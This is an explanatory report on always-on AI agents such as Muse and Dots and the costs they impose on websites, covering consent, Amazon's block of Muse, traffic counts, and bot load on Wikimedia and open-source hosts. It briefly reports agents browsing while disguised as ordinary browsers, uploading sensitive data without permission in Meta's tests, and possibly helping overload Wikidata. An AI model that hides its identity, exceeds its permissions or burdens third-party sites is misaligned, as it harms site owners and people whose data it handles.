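# Always-On AI Agents and the Websites They Visit: Costs, Consent and Accountability

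## How always-on agents reach websites and whose consent is at stake

A persistent agent is an AI system that keeps working on a user's standing instructions, including when the user is away. In September 2026, Meta and OpenAI began offering such agents to the general public, under the names Muse and Dots respectively. These agents do much of their work on other people's websites, where they open and read pages, fill in forms and sometimes make payments. The site owner pays for the servers that handle these visits, often without having agreed to them or knowing which company's software is making them.

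Suppose a user tells an agent to watch a television's page on a shop's website and buy the television once the price falls below $500. The instruction travels from the user's phone to the operator, the company that builds and runs the agent. The shop receives nothing until the agent's browser asks its server for the product page. Loading that page takes many requests, because the browser also fetches the images, style sheets and scripts that the page refers to, and a script may ask the server again for the current price and stock. Each request carries the internet address to which the server sends its answer, and a user-agent string, a line of text that the sender writes to describe the browser or bot and can falsify.

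A language model then has to read the page. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the model receives the browser's current state and issues a command, such as a click or typing, then receives the new state after the browser carries out the command. Some agents work from the page's code, some from screenshots, and some from both. According to Webdesigner Depot's *Meta Just Launched an AI That Uses Websites for You*, Muse's model gets an accessibility tree, the kind of outline of headings, buttons and fields that browsers also produce for screen readers. Today the television costs $560, so the agent stops and checks again later. If it checks every hour for three weeks, the shop serves the page 504 times.

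When Muse next checks, the price is $480. Muse asks its user before buying anything, so it sends a message to the user's phone. Once the user approves, it puts the television in the basket, fills in the delivery form and pays. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) explains that Muse can pay with a one-time card number from Link, a wallet built by the payments company Stripe, which keeps the real card details from the shop. Unless the agent logged in earlier, the shop first learns the customer's name from the delivery form, and the order doesn't have to show whose software placed it.

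The hourly schedule is an assumption, and probably a pessimistic one for now. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that DataDome, a company that sells bot detection, found that Muse's traffic rose and fell over the day as people's activity does and did not look like a scheduled crawl. The imbalance between looking and buying does appear in observed traffic, though. *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees* (Southern, 2026) reports that most of the agent requests another security firm observed in one month went to product and search pages rather than checkout.

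### Muse and Dots

Meta launched Muse in the United States on September 8, 2026. Each user's Muse runs on a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) in Meta's cloud and has its own browser, and users can choose a free tier or subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Muse keeps working after the user closes the app and contacts the user when something changes or when it needs approval. The analytics firm Sensor Tower counted more than 2.5 million downloads in the app's first 13 days, according to Columbus's *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (2026), but that count doesn't show how many people kept using it. On September 29, OpenAI launched Dots, which its *Introducing dots* calls "always-on agents". Each dot also has its own cloud computer and can work around the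 clock. At first, only subscribers to the expensive Pro plan could have one because the feature needs so much computing power, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a reporter for Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026). On December 2, the company extended Dots to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide. Dots can now sign in to websites with a password manager, and Plus users in the US can approve purchases inside ChatGPT.

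### The routes to a site

Site owners have long dealt with crawlers, programs that collect pages in bulk for a search index or for training AI models. A crawler works for its operator, not for any particular user. The big operators mostly name their crawlers. According to the website No Hacks, OpenAI's training crawler sends a user-agent string that contains "GPTBot/1.2" and the address of a page about the bot. A site owner can therefore block GPTBot without blocking other visitors.

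A fetcher, such as Perplexity-User from the AI search company Perplexity, retrieves single pages when a user asks an AI assistant a question. The operator's servers send the request, so the site owner sees a data-centre address and, if the operator discloses it, a name, but not the person who asked. The important difference for a site is that a fetcher in the narrow sense only reads, while an agent can click, type, log in and buy. The label can be loose, however, and McKaye points out that Google lists its Google-Agent as a fetcher although it can fill in forms on a user's behalf, as an agent does.

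Local-browser agents, such as Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, act inside a browser on the user's own device. Their requests travel over the user's home or office connection, from an ordinary browser that may already be logged in to the site. Wang and colleagues note that many agents use browsers built on Chromium, the open-source base of Google's Chrome, so their user-agent strings are generic. The agent therefore looks like a human customer to a site owner who checks only the IP address and user-agent string.

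Muse is a cloud-browser agent, which means its browser runs on the operator's servers. In a sample of Muse requests, DataDome traced 99.3% to cloud and content-delivery networks, which few shoppers browse from. A rule against data-centre addresses will still miss some of Muse's traffic. *How Agents Show Up* (Loosemore, 2026) describes a test by Tom Loosemore, who sent Muse through his British website that tells people when their bins are collected. Over five browser sessions, the visitor appeared as Chrome on desktop Linux, with no header, token or signature naming Muse, and connected from what looked like home broadband and mobile lines on four networks. When he used Muse's Mac app, the visits came through the user's own connection. Loosemore tested one account over three days, so DataDome's sample is the better guide to the bulk of the traffic. His site could recognise Muse only after the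 page's script had run and reported, among other things, that the browser was drawing its graphics in software, while every human visitor's device had a real graphics card. Meta has since begun signing a small share of Muse's requests cryptographically, according to *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026).

The remaining route avoids web pages. Many services offer an API, an interface through which their servers give data directly to other software, and a connector is a ready-made link between an agent and such a service. Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* reports that a user who links an OpenTable or Ticketmaster account to Muse can book a table or a concert with one click. Dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to the Japanese edition of OpenAI's launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026). As with a cloud browser,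 the request usually comes from the operator's machines, but it goes to an interface that the site owner built for software. If the owner requires a key or a linked account, they can tell whose request it is and can count the calls, charge for them or block them.

In Loosemore's test, Muse used the API every time he let it choose how to look up a bin day. His guide to the API asks agents to name themselves in a header, and Muse did, though it had been anonymous in its browser. This suggests that the anonymity results from design and what the site and operator have arranged, not technical necessity.

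A single agent can mix these routes within one task. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT agent had one browser for reading text and another for operating sites through their visual interfaces. A site owner may therefore see what looks like a fetcher on one visit and a shopper on another, with no way to connect both visits to the same user.

### What the visits cost

In economics, an externality is a cost that an activity imposes on someone who is not party to it. When an agent runs an errand, the parties are the user and the operator, and the outsider who bears the cost is mainly the site owner. The most obvious cost is server load, since every page the agent requests takes processor time and bandwidth. Wang and colleagues warn that frequent crawling by AI bots can make a site hard for people to reach. A site funded by advertising also loses income, because advertisers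 pay to reach people, and a user who gets the answer from an agent may never see the page.

The damage to statistics is easier to overlook. A shop that mistakes the television errand for human traffic will count 505 views of the product page and one sale. It might conclude that the page is putting buyers off and pay someone to redesign it. McKaye argues that Google-Agent, which at least identifies itself, already upsets the assumptions behind the tools that site owners use to measure their audience. An agent that doesn't identify itself is worse, because the owner cannot filter it out. To separate agents from people, or just to keep the site up, owners buy detection services from firms such as Cloudflare, HUMAN and DataDome, and their staff spend time deciding which visitors to admit. These firms profit from alarm about bots, so their figures call for some care.

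Some visits can benefit the site owner. The shop in the example sold a television, and its margin will very likely exceed the cost of serving 505 page loads. The eleven other shops where an agent might have compared prices would have served its requests without making a sale. A volunteer-run encyclopedia or a public register has nothing to sell. The incentives also favour more visits. OpenAI attributed the December expansion of Dots to efficiency gains, which lower its own cost per task. Those gains make it affordable to run many more agents, but they don't reduce a website's cost of answering each request.

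### Three consents

Operators have thought most about users' consent. Meta lets people choose which apps Muse connects to and whether it may only read their email or also send it, and it shows them an audit trail of everything the agent has done and plans to do. In the same announcement, Meta offers nothing comparable for the sites Muse visits. Even users' consent has limits. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users* warns that agents with broad access to personal data "may behave in unexpected ways", and Webdesigner Depot cites a Reuters report that Meta's internal tests found cases of sensitive information being uploaded without permission.

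The site owner's consent is a separate matter. An owner gives it fairly clearly by offering a connector, and can refuse it through terms of use, technical blocks or robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors which pages they may read. But to refuse a visitor, the owner needs some way to name it. According to Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, Amazon relied on its Conditions of Use to keep Muse out because there was no name for Muse that it could list in robots.txt. Most owners have probably never considered the question, so it is hard to interpret their silence as either consent or refusal.

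Consent is also at stake for the people whose data appear on the pages, such as sellers, reviewers, forum members and patients in a support group. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* suggests, among other errands, watching for apartments across websites. The user has agreed to that, but the listings site may forbid automated reading in its terms or depend on the advertisements beside each listing. The landlord posted her name and telephone number so that prospective tenants could call her, and she may not want them stored on an AI company's servers next to notes on her other properties. The user cannot consent on behalf of the site or the landlord.

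Operators can reply to the site owner that the agent is only the user's instrument. A person needs no special permission to open a public page, so, on this view, software that opens it for that person needs none either. According to *Meta Published 2 Documents About Muse And Only One Mentions Attacks* (Manic, 2026), Muse browses the web as the user's own activity, and Meta says so only in its engineering post. The argument is strong for a single page that the user would otherwise have opened by hand. It weakens as the agent does things that no person would do, such as checking a price 504 times. It also barely addresses the concern of the landlord, who worries less about someone reading her listing than about a company storing it and combining it with other records.

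Disputes over such visits have ended up in courts, standards bodies and server logs, and four questions make them comparable. Who bore the burden of the visit, whether in money, server load or lost income? Who consented, out of the user, the site owner and the people who appear on the page? Who could be identified, given that a site may learn the customer's name but never the operator's? Which remedy changed what the agent or its operator did? In the television example, the shop bore the load of serving the pages and earned a sale, only the user gave express consent, and the shop could identify the buyer but not the operator. If the shop had objected in the second week, it would have had only an internet address and a generic browser description to act on.

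## Meta's Muse and Amazon's decision to block it

Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of Sunday, September 20, 2026, twelve days after Meta launched it. Amazon says Meta never told it that Muse would visit its store. When Amazon asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, Meta declined. Amazon asked more than once, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026).

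Customers who had sent Muse to shop on Amazon that weekend began to see a pop-up that read "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use" and reminded them that they had agreed to those conditions. Bishop (2026) reported the block late that night in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that on Monday Amazon also filed an amended complaint in its lawsuit against Perplexity, whose Comet agent shops on Amazon too.

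The pop-up relies on Amazon's contract with its customers, to which Meta is not a party. On Amazon's reading, customers who let Muse into their accounts are breaking that contract. They have therefore agreed to two incompatible things, probably without noticing, since few people read a shop's conditions of use before asking software to buy something.

Muse didn't identify itself while browsing, so Amazon must have recognised it by other means, most likely fingerprinting, which identifies software by its technical and behavioural traces. Amazon was better placed to do this than a small public website with anonymous visitors, because Muse logged in to customers' accounts and Amazon could compare each visit with years of that customer's earlier ones.

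### Amazon's grounds and Meta's reply

Amazon gave several news outlets its reasons for blocking Muse, and Constantin collects them. The company says that Muse conceals its identity while browsing, appears to capture and store customers' credentials, and scrapes data from their accounts. It also argues that agents make shopping worse because they skip the personalised parts of Amazon's pages, so people see products that aren't based on their purchase history.

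Amazon's spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, said in a statement that outside applications that buy from other businesses "should operate openly and respect service provider decisions" about whether to take part. She compared Muse to food delivery apps, which take orders for restaurants, and to online travel agencies, which sell airlines' tickets. Amazon had already used almost the same statement, including the comparisons, against Comet. The policy is evidently general, so Amazon would probably have objected to Muse even if Meta had handled passwords differently.

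Food delivery is an awkward precedent for Amazon, though, because restaurants' right to refuse came at least partly from legislation. Some delivery apps listed restaurants without asking them until California's Fair Food Delivery Act of 2020 required an agreement with the restaurant. No equivalent statute yet covers shopping agents.

Meta hasn't answered most of this publicly. It did not respond to the three outlets that Constantin cites, but it had already addressed passwords in its launch announcement. Meta wrote that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" because whatever a user shares goes into secure storage, and the agent can use it from there without seeing it.

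TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) treats the two companies' accounts as partly contradictory, but they are compatible if the language model is distinguished from the company that runs it. Meta says the model cannot read the customer's password. Amazon complains that Muse stores it, and Meta's description confirms this, since the secure storage is part of Meta's cloud system. Keeping the password from the model prevents a malicious web page from tricking the model into revealing it. But once the agent has logged in, it can still open the customer's order history and delivery addresses. This protection also doesn't settle whether a shop should have to accept another company holding its customers' passwords.

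### Retailers' rules for agents

Amazon had been restricting AI companies' bots for more than a year before Muse appeared, mainly through robots.txt. Digiday reported in August 2025 that Amazon had added bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and Mistral to that file, which already listed Anthropic, Perplexity and Project Mariner, an agent Google was developing. Amazon had also already refused OpenAI's training crawler. In November 2025 it added a rule against ChatGPT-User, which fetches live information for people using ChatGPT (Modern Retail, 2025), and listed OpenAI's search crawler as well. eMarketer's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* points out that such entries aren't legally binding and that bots can ignore them.

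Amazon had no name for Muse to put in that file, so in September 2026 it had to go from asking bots to stay away to blocking one. TechSpot reported that Amazon was working to block agents from Google and OpenAI too. By mid-October, users of OpenAI's Dots, xAI's Grok and an agent from the startup Instinct were complaining that their agents could not use Amazon, according to a report in The Verge excerpted in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026). These complaints are weaker evidence of blocking than the pop-up, because they are social media posts and an agent can fail at a checkout for many reasons.

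TechSpot reports that Amazon's terms require outside bots to identify themselves, and Amazon says Muse breaks that rule. eBay's user agreement, in a version that took effect in February 2026, bars agents from placing orders without human review unless they have eBay's permission. An agent could follow one of these rules and break the other. Muse browses anonymously, but it asks its user before paying, so its purchases arguably get human review. An agent that identified itself but bought a television on a standing instruction, without eBay's permission, would satisfy Amazon's identification rule and break eBay's review rule.

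Neither rule is easy to enforce. When Muse's user approves a purchase, the approval passes between a phone and Meta's servers, and the shop receives only the order. eBay can't tell from its own logs whether anyone looked at the order first. Amazon has a similar problem, because an agent that breaks its rule looks like a customer until Amazon finds other evidence. Both companies depend either on operators being honest about what their agents do or on detecting violations.

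Other businesses also restrict agents. Yelp admits only agents whose operators pay for its data licensing programme, and Delta Air Lines stops agents from booking tickets for users, according to the excerpt on Slashdot. JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab confirmed that they keep agents out of customers' accounts for security reasons. Users also reported that agents could no longer use Cars.com and Amtrak, so some companies may be blocking agents without announcing it.

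By early October, Meta had agreements with Walmart, Gap, Sephora, Best Buy and others that let Muse shop on their sites. Shopify, whose software runs many independent online shops, opened its network of storefronts to agents. Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) found retailers still divided in November, as the holiday season began. A user's permission therefore doesn't give Muse access to every shop. Someone who tells Muse to find the cheapest coffee machine gets the cheapest one among the shops that admit Muse, and may not realise that Amazon wasn't included.

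### Security and advertising

Goswami expected this division within two days of the block. *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026) says that the retailers that resist, like Amazon, want to keep control of human attention, which they can sell to advertisers and use to suggest additional purchases. *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) puts Amazon's advertising revenue at $68.6 billion a year, nearly 10% of its total revenue. Advertising very likely accounts for a higher share of Amazon's profit, because showing an advertisement costs far less than storing and delivering a parcel.

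Much of this money comes from sellers who pay to have their products appear among the search results. A person looking for a coffee machine scrolls past the sponsored ones and sometimes clicks. An agent told to find a certain type of machine under $100 has no reason to browse them, so Amazon loses the revenue from those clicks. If the agent does click on a sponsored listing, the seller pays for a click by a program. Sellers would presumably lower their bids once they noticed, gradually reducing what Amazon earns from every click.

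Amazon also has its own shopping assistants. Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) describes one, Alexa for Shopping, which Amazon added to its search bar in May 2026. It appears by default and answers some queries with comparisons and suggestions. Amazon's Buy for Me service makes purchases for customers from other companies' websites. Amazon says the service has grown from 65,000 products at launch to more than half a million. Amazon is therefore an operator as well as a site owner, and the duty to work openly and respect a site's refusal would apply to Buy for Me as it does to Muse.

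Amazon's security complaint may still be valid. JPMorgan Chase and Schwab don't rely on sponsored search results for their income, and they made the same decision about agents in customers' accounts. Muse has also had security problems, including a zero-day (a flaw that outsiders know about before the maker has a fix) that Meta has patched, according to Columbus. If a thief got into someone's Amazon account through Muse, the customer would probably complain to Amazon first, and Amazon would have to work out from its logs whether the customer, the agent or the thief had placed the order. That would be much easier if the agent identified itself.

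Still, the commercial motive explains more of what Amazon has done. Amazon also blocked ChatGPT-User, which identifies itself by name, so identification was evidently not enough to gain access. Walmart and Best Buy also have customer accounts and stored payment cards to protect, yet they agreed to terms for admitting Muse. Walmart sells advertising on its site too, which suggests that an advertising business doesn't by itself force a retailer to block agents, although Walmart has much less advertising revenue to lose. The two retailers' agreements may well give Muse a safer way to use their sites than the anonymous browser that Amazon faced, and if so, they show that companies can solve the security problem by negotiating.

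Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has talked about agents mainly in commercial terms. In October he told investors that hardly anyone yet buys through agents, because using another company's agent is "still not great" and no easier than going straight to the shop. In November he said at a conference that Amazon hadn't ruled out allowing agents on its site but would want a "fair exchange of value". If so few people use them, Amazon can't yet be losing much to agents, so the block looks like a precaution against a larger loss later. Herrera cites a 2025 Morgan Stanley forecast that agents could account for $190 billion to $385 billion of US online spending by 2030, or 10% to 20% of the market.

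By late November the two companies were negotiating. People familiar with the talks told Herrera that the main issues were how Muse would handle Amazon's search results and advertising. They also mentioned Amazon's fear that agents would weaken its relationship with its customers, and the question of how Muse would technically connect to the store, which would involve passwords and identity. Any agreement would probably need the approval of both chief executives, and it was unclear whether the companies were close to one.

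The block seems to have persuaded Meta to discuss terms for access, after it had declined Amazon's requests to remove the store. Amazon could apply that pressure because Meta needs Amazon for Muse. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse by October, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, says they use it most for shopping. A shopping agent is noticeably worse without Amazon. Few site owners have nearly as much leverage, and one that sells nothing would have little to bargain with even if it could recognise Muse's visits.

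### What the traffic counts show

Muse became fully available on September 22, two days after Amazon's block began, and DataDome's published count starts that day. Pogorelec reports that Muse made 29.1 million requests to sites on DataDome's network in the 12 days to October 3, or about 2.4 million a day. In a sample of requests, 8.9% reached pages that DataDome classes as sensitive, such as logins, payment pages, account creation, shopping carts and forms. Forms received 81% of these sensitive requests, about eight times as many as login pages. Logins therefore made up just under 1% of the sample, and payment, cart and account-creation pages together made up about the same share. These shares fit an agent that mostly looks things up and only occasionally does something with consequences.

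Muse still makes far fewer requests than the crawlers do. DataDome counted nearly 25 billion requests from AI agents and crawlers together in the third quarter of 2026, 41.5% more than in the previous quarter. That is around 270 million a day, more than a hundred times Muse's rate. Two Meta crawlers, Meta-ExternalAgent and Meta-WebIndexer, made 12.4 billion of those requests. When AI traffic overloads a site's server, a crawler is a more likely cause than Muse, and it may well be one of Meta's.

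Requests from agents that drive a browser are growing much faster than that total. DataDome counted 12.5 million requests from what it calls agentic browsers in August and 58.2 million in September. Muse accounted for a third of the September requests, but even without it the figure was 38.7 million, three times August's. ChatGPT's cloud browser sent more requests than any other agent that month.

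These monthly totals understate Muse's daily traffic, because it was fully available for only nine days in September. Subtracting the other browsers' requests leaves 19.5 million for Muse that month, or about 2.2 million a day if nearly all of them came in those nine days. The other browsers together averaged 1.3 million a day over the whole month, so Muse was probably sending more requests than all of its rivals combined within days of its full release. Its traffic also seems to have been rising, since the count to October 3 leaves about 9.6 million requests for the first three days of October, or 3.2 million a day. This rise is a poor guide to later growth, because it came in the first weeks of a heavily publicised product.

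HUMAN Security found much the same thing in October, when Muse sent most of the AI agent requests the firm saw, Southern reported in Search Engine Journal. Because the two companies have different customers, their agreement makes it more credible that Muse became the largest source of these requests. It doesn't establish the size of the traffic on the web as a whole, since each firm sees only the sites that employ it.

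Cloudflare's Radar service measures how much of the traffic through Cloudflare's network comes from bots and how much from people. Its bot category includes search-engine crawlers, monitoring services and fraudsters' scripts as well as AI agents, so the bot share can rise without any change in the number of persistent agents. The number of agents can also grow without raising the bot share, because traffic from an agent that passes for an ordinary browser may be counted as human.

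DataDome published its figures with advice that serves its commercial interest. Jerome Segura, its head of threat research, urged organisations to validate agents' identity and understand their intent, which is roughly what the firm offers to do for them. The sites it measured may also get a higher share of automated visits than an average site, because a shop or ticket seller that pays for bot detection has probably already had trouble with bots.

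The 29.1 million requests also can't be converted into a number of visits or users, because one page load can produce a single request or dozens, depending on the page and on whether the firm counts images and scripts. Nor does the total measure how much work the visits create for servers. A request for a stored image takes almost no work, while a search through a large catalogue can take a substantial amount.

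Missed agents, by contrast, make the figures too low. A firm can count a request only if it recognises it as Muse's, which could skew the finding that 99.3% of the sampled requests came from cloud and content-delivery networks. If DataDome identified Muse partly by data-centre addresses, the sample would contain few requests from anywhere else. In Loosemore's test, Muse did arrive through what looked like home broadband and mobile lines. Agents that run in a local browser are even harder to count. DataDome recorded a 65% fall in Comet's traffic between July and September, which may mean that people stopped using Comet or that DataDome became worse at telling it from Chrome.

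## The load that bots put on Wikipedia and open-source sites

The most detailed accounts of what automated visitors cost a website come from nonprofit and open-source hosts. Nearly all are about crawlers, and most predate Muse and Dots. They are still useful for judging persistent agents, because the cost of answering requests depends largely on which pages are requested and how often, regardless of the sender.

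The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, stores copies of recently requested pages in caches at data centres near readers. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) explain in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that if someone in the region has recently opened an article, the nearest data centre can send its copy at once. Otherwise the request goes to a core data centre, which has to look the page up and send it back. People tend to read the same articles, so the caches answer most of their requests. Crawlers read in bulk, including pages that hardly anyone opens, so their requests reach the core data centres far more often.

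Bots accounted for about 35% of Wikimedia's page views but at least 65% of its most expensive traffic. If the two shares cover comparable traffic, a bot's page view causes on average at least 3.4 times as much expensive traffic as a person's. Wikimedia's staff discovered the 65% share while moving some systems, when they noticed that little of the traffic reaching the core data centres ran JavaScript as a browser would. That test would miss a bot that operates a real browser, as Muse does. heise online's *Wikipedia* reports that Wikimedia first attributed a rise in traffic in May and June 2025 to human visitors, then later attributed a large part of it to disguised bots.

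The extra load became visible when former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024. His English Wikipedia article got more than 2.8 million views in a day, which the site could handle. But many people also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and network traffic doubled. For about an hour a few of Wikimedia's internet connections were full, and pages loaded slowly for some readers. Bots didn't cause that surge, but they had used up much of the spare capacity. The bandwidth that Wikimedia used for multimedia downloads had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of programs collecting images for AI models. (Later accounts often drop the word "multimedia". Petrillo and Müller, in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, present the 50% as growth in bandwidth generally.)

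Mueller and colleagues don't put a price on any of this. They describe the burden mainly as staff time, since engineers have to keep blocking crawlers before readers notice a problem. Donors pay for those engineers and for the servers, and *Mining the commons* argues that they are therefore unwittingly subsidising the training of commercial AI models. Wikipedia's licence gives consent for anyone to copy its articles, but it doesn't oblige Wikimedia to deliver them as fast as a crawler requests them.

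Wikimedia may have caused some of the pressure itself. In a comment under a reprint of the post, a Wikipedia contributor who signs as HaeB pointed out that Wikimedia had long told bulk users to download its dumps, which are ready-made files of its text, but had published no dump of its images and videos for over a decade. Anyone who wanted those had to fetch them individually. Mueller replied that bots also scrape text that the dumps contain, and that companies scraping the whole web probably prefer one tool that works on every site. That seems right about the AI companies, but the missing dump still hurts honest bulk users. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Responsible Use of Infrastructure* (2025), notes from a session at a Wikimedia hackathon, records that Wikimedia Finland expected to spend three months downloading about a petabyte of media for its calculations. In its revised robot policy, Wikimedia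 asks media downloaders to stay under 25 megabits a second unless it grants an exception. At that speed, a petabyte takes about ten years to download.

### Answers computed on demand

Some requests take a lot of computing because the server has to work out a new answer each time. Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts, has a public query service that can answer questions such as which large cities have a female mayor. Two people seldom write exactly the same query, so stored answers are rarely useful, and a complicated query can keep the database busy for many seconds.

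On May 7, 2026, scrapers (programs that extract data from websites in bulk) began to overload this service, and the outage lasted almost four days. At the peak, half of all outside requests timed out, and six servers were answering from data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026). Wikimedia's engineers report in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026) that the overloaded database started rejecting updates from Wikimedia's own software as well as outside queries. As its data fell further behind, a safeguard began to slow down requests to Wikidata itself.

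The engineers limited the heaviest users on Friday, May 8, but the outage continued over the weekend. They had chosen whom to limit from a sample of one in every 128 requests across all Wikimedia sites, and the sample had missed a scraper. They found it on Monday in the query service's own logs, and once they limited it, timeouts fell back to normal. The scraper's queries were probably few but heavy. A program that sent 1,000 slow queries a day would appear in such a sample only about eight times. The service was also already fragile because it runs on database software that its developers abandoned in 2018.

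In October 2026, Wikimedia said that agents operated by OpenAI had made millions of requests to its sites and hundreds of thousands of data queries, and may have contributed to the May outage, according to Greig's *Wikimedia Foundation* (2026). This is the only well-documented overload that may involve agents, and the link is uncertain. Wikimedia blamed "aggressive web scrapers" in its incident report without naming OpenAI, and Novaknown notes that Wikimedia hasn't said whether OpenAI's agents were the scraper that the sample missed. The agents can't have been Dots, which OpenAI launched more than four months after the outage. The case is therefore poor evidence of how consumer agents behave, but it does show that agents can write their own database queries, whereas a crawler mostly follows links.

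### Read the Docs, code hosts and libraries

Read the Docs, which hosts documentation for open-source software, is unusual in having published what a crawler cost it. In May 2024, a single crawler downloaded 73 terabytes of zipped pages from the site, almost 10 of them in one day, and the bandwidth cost more than $5,000. Read the Docs' *AI crawlers need to be more respectful* (2024) attributes this to a bug that made the crawler download the same files hundreds of times, including one that had not changed since 2021. A crawler can check whether a file has changed before downloading it again, which takes a few hundred bytes instead of several million, but this one did not. Read the Docs' own setup made the problem worse, because an old link led the crawler to an address that bypassed the cache.

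The crawler's operator answered the complaint and paid for the bandwidth. Read the Docs had less success the following month, when someone used a Facebook downloading tool to take another 10 terabytes. Its email to the contact address in the tool's user-agent string bounced, and Facebook never replied to its other messages. Both visitors had identified themselves, so to get its money back, Read the Docs evidently also needed someone at the company to answer.

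Code hosts let visitors see each file as it stood after each change, and their servers build these pages on demand. A project with 1,000 files and 10,000 changes can have up to 10 million of them. A programmer might look at a dozen, but a crawler that follows every link will try to read them all. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) lists the code host SourceHut among the projects that have complained, and says that lawsuits aren't a practical option for sites like these. Crawlers have also gone through Wikimedia's code review site and bug tracker, which few Wikipedia readers visit.

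Search pages cause similar trouble. OSnews' *FOSS infrastructure is under attack by AI companies* quotes an administrator of a public archive who doesn't pay extra for bandwidth but lacks the computing power to answer all the searches bots run. The archive could buy more servers, but the administrator thinks that would be pointless if the bots keep increasing their traffic.

Far less traffic than Wikipedia gets can overwhelm a small site. Semantic Lab's *AI Scrapers vs Wikibase* (2025) examines about two weeks of logs from a small research database at the Pratt Institute in New York. The database was receiving 700 to 900 requests a minute. Only 15% of the requests came from bots that identified themselves. Most of the rest appeared to come from people using ordinary browsers, but that many human visitors is implausible for a specialist database, and the lab concluded that they were bots in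 disguise. It put the site behind Cloudflare, which reduced the load on the server.

Two surveys from April 2025 suggest that such problems are common among libraries and archives. The GLAM-E Lab, which studies open access to cultural collections, heard from 43 institutions, 39 of which reported a recent increase in traffic, according to NISO's *Of AI Training Bots and Cultural Heritage* (2025). Bots tended to arrive in short swarms, so a site's average traffic over a month can look harmless even if the site has crashed several times. The Confederation of Open Access Repositories (COAR) received 66 responses from its members, who run online archives of research. Knowledgespeak reports that more than 90% encountered AI bots regularly, often more than once a week, and that many had their services disrupted.

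Neither survey can show what share of such sites has the problem. The GLAM-E Lab sent its questions to mailing lists, and archivists whose servers have just crashed are more likely to answer than those who have noticed no problem. The lab says its report isn't a comprehensive study. Respondents were also often unsure whose bots they were seeing, since many bots disguise themselves.

### What hosts tried and whom it affected

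Hosts usually start with a rate limit, which caps how many requests a visitor may make in a given time. They often count requests by internet address, and large crawlers get around this by spreading requests over many addresses. Read the Docs had such limits and found them ineffective. Lavagetto (2026), a Wikimedia engineer, objected to one proposal for per-address limits because a bot with many addresses would get a much higher total allowance than a volunteer's bot, which typically has one.

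Wikimedia has since tried to base its request limits on who sends the requests. In March 2026, about a third of the requests to its APIs came from software that didn't identify itself, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026). Wikimedia gave those requests a low limit and planned a higher one for software that identifies itself or logs in. Bots that Wikipedia's volunteers have approved are exempt if they log in. Wikimedia's caches work less well for logged-in requests, so it had previously advised bots not to log in. It expects little effect at current traffic levels and plans to improve caching for logged-in software.

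Blocks are cruder. A host that refuses a whole network, such as every address belonging to a cloud provider, also refuses a student who has rented a server there to run a small script. According to MediaWiki's page about responsible reuse, scrapers increasingly send their requests through home internet connections, so a block can also shut out ordinary readers. When scrapers took down the Wikidata query service in January 2026, an engineer hurriedly blocked traffic and shut out a user whose program made two requests an hour. The rate limits of May 2026 also affected legitimate users, and Wikimedia later lifted the limits.

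Blocking worked for Read the Docs, at least in the short term. When it temporarily blocked everything that Cloudflare classed as an AI crawler, its download traffic fell by 75%, from about 800 gigabytes a day to 200. Blocking has caused more problems for research repositories. COAR (2025) warns that some have accidentally excluded the indexes and aggregators that help people find their papers. COAR's guidance on dealing with bots, which Goldenberg-Hart announced in *Dealing with AI Bots* in January 2026, concludes that there is no "silver bullet".

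Some hosts make a visitor's browser do a small amount of computation before letting it in. Anubis, a free program that sits in front of a web server, sends the browser a proof-of-work challenge containing a piece of text. The browser must find a number that, combined with the text and run through a hash function (a calculation whose output looks random), gives a result starting with a certain number of zeros. It can only do this by trial and error, which takes about 65,000 attempts on average if the result must start with four zeros in hexadecimal, which has 16 digits. The server checks the answer with one calculation, then gives the browser a cookie that lets it in for a while.

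For most people, the Anubis puzzle means a short wait on their first visit. A scraper that discards its cookies and changes its address with every request has to solve a new puzzle each time, and one that can't run JavaScript can't get in at all. Anubis also blocks people who have switched JavaScript off and simple scripts run by librarians, unless the host makes an exception. Older phones take longer to solve the puzzle than a crawler's servers do. Anubis still seemed less draconian to the archive administrator than alternatives such as broad blocklists.

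A login page would keep out more bots, but the institutions in the GLAM-E Lab's survey were reluctant to require one, according to the Museums Association's *AI scraper bots are disrupting online collections, report finds* (2025). Many exist to give the public free access, so a login would defeat part of their purpose.

### What carries over to persistent agents

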